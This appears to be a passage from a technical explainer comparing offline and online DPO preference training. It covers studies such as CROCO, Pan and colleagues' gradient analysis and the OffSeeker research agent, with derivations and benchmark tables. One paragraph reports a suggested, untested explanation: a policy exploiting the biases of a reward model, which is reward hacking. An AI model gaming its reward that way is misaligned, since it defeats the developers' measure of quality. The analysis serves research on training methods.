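Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found that offline DPO beat online DPO in a direct comparison. For the offline version, EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, wrote 64 responses to each prompt before training, and a fixed reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was used as the preferred one, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average was used as the rejected one. In the online version, the policy wrote 16 responses per prompt during training, and the same reward model scored them.

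Offline DPO raised the average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points after 200 updates and kept that gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's score.

These figures are points on an average of seven Danish tests, not win rates. The tests cover skills such as reading comprehension, idioms and grammar, and the model started at 65.0. A model could become much better at open-ended conversation without changing this average. The offline models usually beat the starting models on open-ended prompts, but the researchers compared online and offline DPO only on the Danish tests.

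The lead is also small. The tests have between 286 and 2,048 questions each, so an average of seven accuracies near 65% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The error on a difference between two models is smaller because both answer the same questions. But the main results show a gain of 1.0 points for offline DPO in Danish, not 0.6. These two results are apparently for the same method, and they differ by about as much as the online and offline methods do.

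The conditions were also unequal. If reward scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 responses is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 16 is about 1.8 above. Offline DPO therefore had better winning responses to learn from. The researchers describe searching for good training settings for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but they don't describe a separate search for online DPO.

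Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call their result "suggestive" and attribute online DPO's poor performance to a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the biases of an external reward model. They did not test this explanation, which could be done by tracking whether the reward model's scores diverge from those of an independent judge. The flat result on the Danish tests is weak evidence for exploitation, because over-optimised policies usually improve before they get worse. Online DPO also beat offline DPO in experiments by Meta and by Swamy and colleagues, both of which used external reward models.

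They also argue that the offline pairs should come from the policy being trained. When they trained EuroLLM-9B on a smaller model's responses, it gained about 0.2 points on average across seven languages, compared with 0.4 when they used its own responses. The smaller model's responses were probably also worse, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model on its own responses.

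### Does online DPO reduce to supervised fine-tuning?

The CROCO researchers also cite a theoretical result to explain why online DPO did poorly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that online DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses when people or a stronger model write those responses before training and the current policy writes only the losing ones.

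When $\beta$ is small, the weight on every pair in the DPO gradient is close to $\beta/2$, so the gradient is roughly

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The losers come from the current policy, so their term averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Only the winners' term remains, and it is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. Keeping the next term in $\beta$ adds a KL penalty:

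$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the fixed source of the winners. The approximation requires small margins between the implicit rewards. In the worked pair from the beach post, the actual weight was 0.0426, so the approximation of 0.05 was already about 17% too high. The proof also assumes that the winner and loser are drawn independently. No judge compares them, so the stored response counts as the winner even if the policy has learned to write a better one.

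Pan and colleagues checked the result with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which started with a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 12.7%. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 37.6% with this form of online DPO and 35.8% with supervised fine-tuning on the same winning responses. On another dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%, respectively.

The theorem doesn't cover CROCO's online DPO, where the current policy writes both responses. For the simplest case, in which a judge compares two fresh samples, the same approximation gives a different result. The average gradient over all the policy's samples is zero, so the losers' term is exactly the negative of the winners' term. Subtracting it doubles the winners' term, and the gradient becomes

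$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

This resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that the winning responses come from the current policy and can improve as it does. It is equivalent, up to a constant, to a policy gradient whose reward is the probability that a response beats another sample from the same policy. This calculation does not imply that online DPO should stall.

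Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that improving the preferred responses helps offline training more than changing the rejected ones. When the rejected responses were the worst available, replacing low-quality preferred responses with the best ones raised the UltraFeedback win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred responses were the best available, changing the rejected ones moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. Adding on-policy data as 10% of the mixture raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses in the offline data were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

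### Stronger and weaker teachers

If a strong model's answers are available, a developer may not need preference training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, training models to imitate GPT-4's answers beat AI-feedback pipelines that started with a weaker model's answers. The gains from AI feedback also varied considerably with the base model, the evaluation and the model giving the feedback.

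Later work suggests that this depends on the teacher being better than the student. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) filtered UltraFeedback to keep only preferred responses from models weaker than the Llama 3 models being trained. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses made the Llama models considerably worse, while DPO on the same pairs improved them. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B.

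Even without this filtering, training a model to imitate the preferred responses can work badly. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Llama 3 8B had an AlpacaEval win rate below 3% after supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, compared with about 5% after DPO. Pan and colleagues had much more success with supervised fine-tuning, but they used a reward model to select the best responses from several sources.

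Another of Pan and colleagues' formulas helps to explain how DPO can learn from a weaker model. If winners and losers are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues' formula allows a policy trained with DPO to surpass the winning responses in its data if the winners and losers differ in the right way, although they write that DPO is limited by the winners' quality. Suppose a strong model answers carefully 90% of the time, and it trains on pairs from a weaker model in which 60% of the winners and 50% of the losers are careful. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners would pull the strong model down towards 60%. With $\beta = 1$, DPO would multiply its odds of answering carefully by 1.5,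 from 9 to 13.5, which raises the share of careful answers to 93%.

This matters to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to imitate. They may still be able to train on stored preference pairs from weaker models.

### When sampling is expensive

A summary takes seconds to generate, but a research agent may search the web many times before it answers. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent entirely offline. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 recorded research sessions. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

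The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. The scores are the percentages of questions each agent answered correctly on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
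| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker, which was trained offline, and the online-trained agent each lead on three benchmarks. They learned from different data, so the comparison shows that an offline agent can be competitive, but not that offline training is as good with the same data. OffSeeker had most of its ability after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then added 1.0 to 3.9 points.

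Zhou and colleagues also list results suggesting that online training can add much more. WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, scored 28.3 on BrowseComp-ZH after supervised fine-tuning and 44.1 after reinforcement learning. DeepDive-9B's score, however, fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

To measure the cost of online training, the researchers ran GRPO for 50 updates. Search fees came to about $350, and each update took 20–30 minutes on 64 GPUs. At 25 minutes per update, the run used about 1,300 GPU-hours, which would cost more than the searches if each GPU-hour cost more than about 27 cents.

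Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of offline training at zero, which leaves out the cost of collecting the data. At an average of 11.2 tool calls per task, the 33,000 recorded sessions would have needed about 370,000 calls, not all of them searches. The GRPO run made about 350,000 searches for $350. Offline training therefore saves money mostly because several developers can train on the same recorded sessions, while each online run needs new ones.

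### Conditions that favour each approach

| Condition | Favours offline training | Favours online training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | It rarely writes good responses, and a judge usually prefers the stored ones | It already writes good responses, for example after earlier preference training |
| Judge quality | The stored labels are reliable, but the available judge or reward model is weak or easy to exploit | The judge remains accurate on new responses, and people check what the policy is learning |
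| Data source | The stored winners are better than the policy's own responses, or the policy wrote the pairs recently | The stored responses are poor or very unlike the policy's own, or the policy has already trained on them |
| Cost of sampling | Responses need long tool use or human judgement, or suitable pairs already exist | Responses are short and cheap to generate and judge |

These conditions can conflict. For example, a research agent may write good responses but be expensive to sample. Training it offline on a large batch of its own attempts, as OffSeeker does, is then a reasonable compromise.

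They can also change during training, as they did for Zephyr after one round. A developer who starts with stored pairs can repeat Sun and colleagues' comparison after each round and switch once the policy's responses usually win.
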